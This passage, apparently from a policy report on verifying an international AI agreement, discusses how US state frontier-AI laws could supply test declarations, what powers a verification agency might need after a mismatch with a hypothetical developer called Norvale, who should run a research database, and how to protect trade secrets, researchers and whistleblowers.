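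Daley recommends tests in which the parties agree beforehand what kind of cheating to look for, disclose who is funding the work, have others repeat it and report confidence intervals. Some methods would have to stay secret, because a full account of which searches failed would help anyone planning to evade them.

Verification methods can be tested before a treaty exists. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin as national or unofficial exercises.

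### Could US state laws supply the declarations?

This trial would test whether analysts can find projects, but it wouldn't give them a declaration to check. For test declarations, researchers could try using the disclosures that three US state laws require AI developers to make about themselves. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that some duties in Illinois, including an annual audit, begin a year later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws follow the same basic template.

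They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Norvale's run on 512 chips was nearly 300 times below the compute threshold.

None of the laws requires a list of research. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, giving the release date, languages, output types and intended uses, and summarising its risk assessments. New York requires the same framework and report, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out, so one company's filings in the two states count as one source.

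The nearest thing to a declaration form is in the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The state opened registration in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The form overlaps only slightly with the AI entry assumed for Norvale:

| Field in the AI entry | Nearest item in New York's form | Value as a test |
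|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Every name the developer does business under, and its main owners | Good for testing name matching, if the state publishes these details |
| Place | Main office and all offices in New York | Poor, since laboratories and data centres elsewhere need not appear |
| General subject | None | None |
| Responsible staff | Contacts for official enquiries, which the state will not publish | None |

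The reports on new models offer a better test. A developer must publish one for every frontier model it releases, including substantially modified versions, so the set of reports, like a declaration, can be incomplete. Analysts could search public code, products and job advertisements for released models that have no report. They could seldom prove a violation, though, because outsiders often can't tell whether a model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

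Analysts could also compare developers' reports with the accounts that some outside evaluators publish, since a developer has to summarise how far evaluators were involved. This resembles comparing two states' declarations of a joint nuclear project.

These reports largely leave out the research models that matter most for an AI agreement. A company that uses a model only internally has not "deployed" it under the laws, so it doesn't have to publish a report. Large developers must send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the state keeps these confidential. An official could check whether the summaries mention an unreleased model that the company has described in a blog post, but an omission might only mean that the company hasn't assessed that model.

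Some university research would be missing too. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that rewrote the original law, exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

Illinois may come closest to providing correct answers against which to test the method. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, although the developer may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. With the developer's consent, researchers could use public records to guess what the redacted passages contain, and the auditor could tell them only how many guesses were right. The audit concerns compliance with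 safety rules, so the auditor has no duty to look for unlisted research projects.

These laws could therefore help researchers practise matching names, dates and models. They can't show how well analysts find undeclared research, because the laws don't require anyone to declare research.

### What a verifier could do after a mismatch

Suppose an agreement is in force and Norvale still hasn't explained its curriculum model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* concludes that self-reporting by developers doesn't remove the need for outside oversight. A verification agency would need powers that increase with the strength of its evidence:

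| Power | What it could settle about Norvale | Evidence that might justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | Which entry is meant to cover the model | One sentence in a preprint |
| Demand dated records | When Norvale built the model, and on which chips | An answer that doesn't fit the published code |
| Have agreed software review the code | Whether the model uses a restricted method | Records that suggest a separate project |
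| Interview staff | Who worked on it, and why | Gaps or contradictions in the records |
| Search an undeclared site | Whether other work continues there | Several independent signs of hidden work |

Interviews would matter more in AI verification than in nuclear inspections, because there may be no material to sample. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors an explicit right to interview staff at a facility. He suggests that the country of the researcher being interviewed might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect the researcher from the inspectors, but could discourage honest answers if the government was involved in the research under investigation.

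Scher suggests search warrants from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets states request short-notice inspections that the inspected state can't refuse, but no state has ever done so. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that states tend not to request such inspections when the suspected state has a powerful protector, and propose that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically.

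It would be safer to let a public document trigger a question automatically, but leave the decision on an inspection to people who have seen the other evidence. If documents triggered inspections automatically, a forged preprint could send inspectors to Norvale.

The questions would also need short deadlines, because an enrichment plant takes years to build but Norvale's training run took 20 days. Daley points out that if inspectors detect a prohibited run only after someone has finished and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

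### Who should run the database

Krawec suggests that independent researchers, international organisations or governments could do this work. Independent researchers could start soonest, but they would have no access to confidential declarations once an agreement existed. The best arrangement is probably to keep a public collection of documents separate from a closed system inside the verification agency, where analysts would compare the documents with declarations. Outsiders could then correct errors in the public collection without learning what any company had declared.

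At least two institutions in rival countries should keep dated copies, so that neither government could quietly remove an embarrassing document. Confidential reports would need a separate, secure channel. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them between US states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

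If many countries joined the agreement, the agency would probably need its own inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones. The analysis was done at a two-day research event, so it is only a rough guide to what would work for AI.

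Hiring those inspectors would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Someone able to judge whether the curriculum model was a separate project could earn several times as much working for Norvale.

### Protecting trade secrets and people

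A database that helps an agency find undeclared research could also help Norvale's competitors. Daley warns that someone who combines compliance data with hiring, publications, power use and supply records may be able to infer a company's development schedule. Companies and governments would then want to reveal less, so inspectors would be less certain and would probably ask for more access. Krawec's feasibility rating doesn't account for this risk.

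Daley proposes separating the information inspectors need from the secrets around it, and letting the inspected party check what the inspectors collect, keep and disclose. An inspector needs to know whether Norvale should have declared the curriculum model separately, but may not need to learn how the model orders text.

Confidential computing, a technology the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, might help. It lets two parties run a program they have both reviewed on data they keep from each other, and they see only the result. The agency could supply project names found in public records, and Norvale could supply its internal list of declared projects. The program would report only the names that had no match. The Board cautions that the technology is unlikely to withstand every attack by a state. Norvale could also put a false name on its list, so inspectors would still need to check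 the list against other records.

Individual researchers need protection from the agency as well as from their employers. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression or excessive surveillance, and a file on 20,000 AI researchers would be useful for both. The tags that Krawec suggests for the public database cover countries, companies, models and hardware, but not individual researchers. It makes sense to keep researchers out of the public tags and to match names only in the closed system, after a question about an organisation has come up. The agency should record every search for a person, and someone outside the agency should review those records.

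Whistleblowers need even stronger protection, because they may reveal what public records can't. Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. California's law bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger to the public or a violation of the law, so a report of an undeclared research project would be protected only if it fell into one of those categories. Illinois defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might exclude an engineer who only trained the undeclared model.
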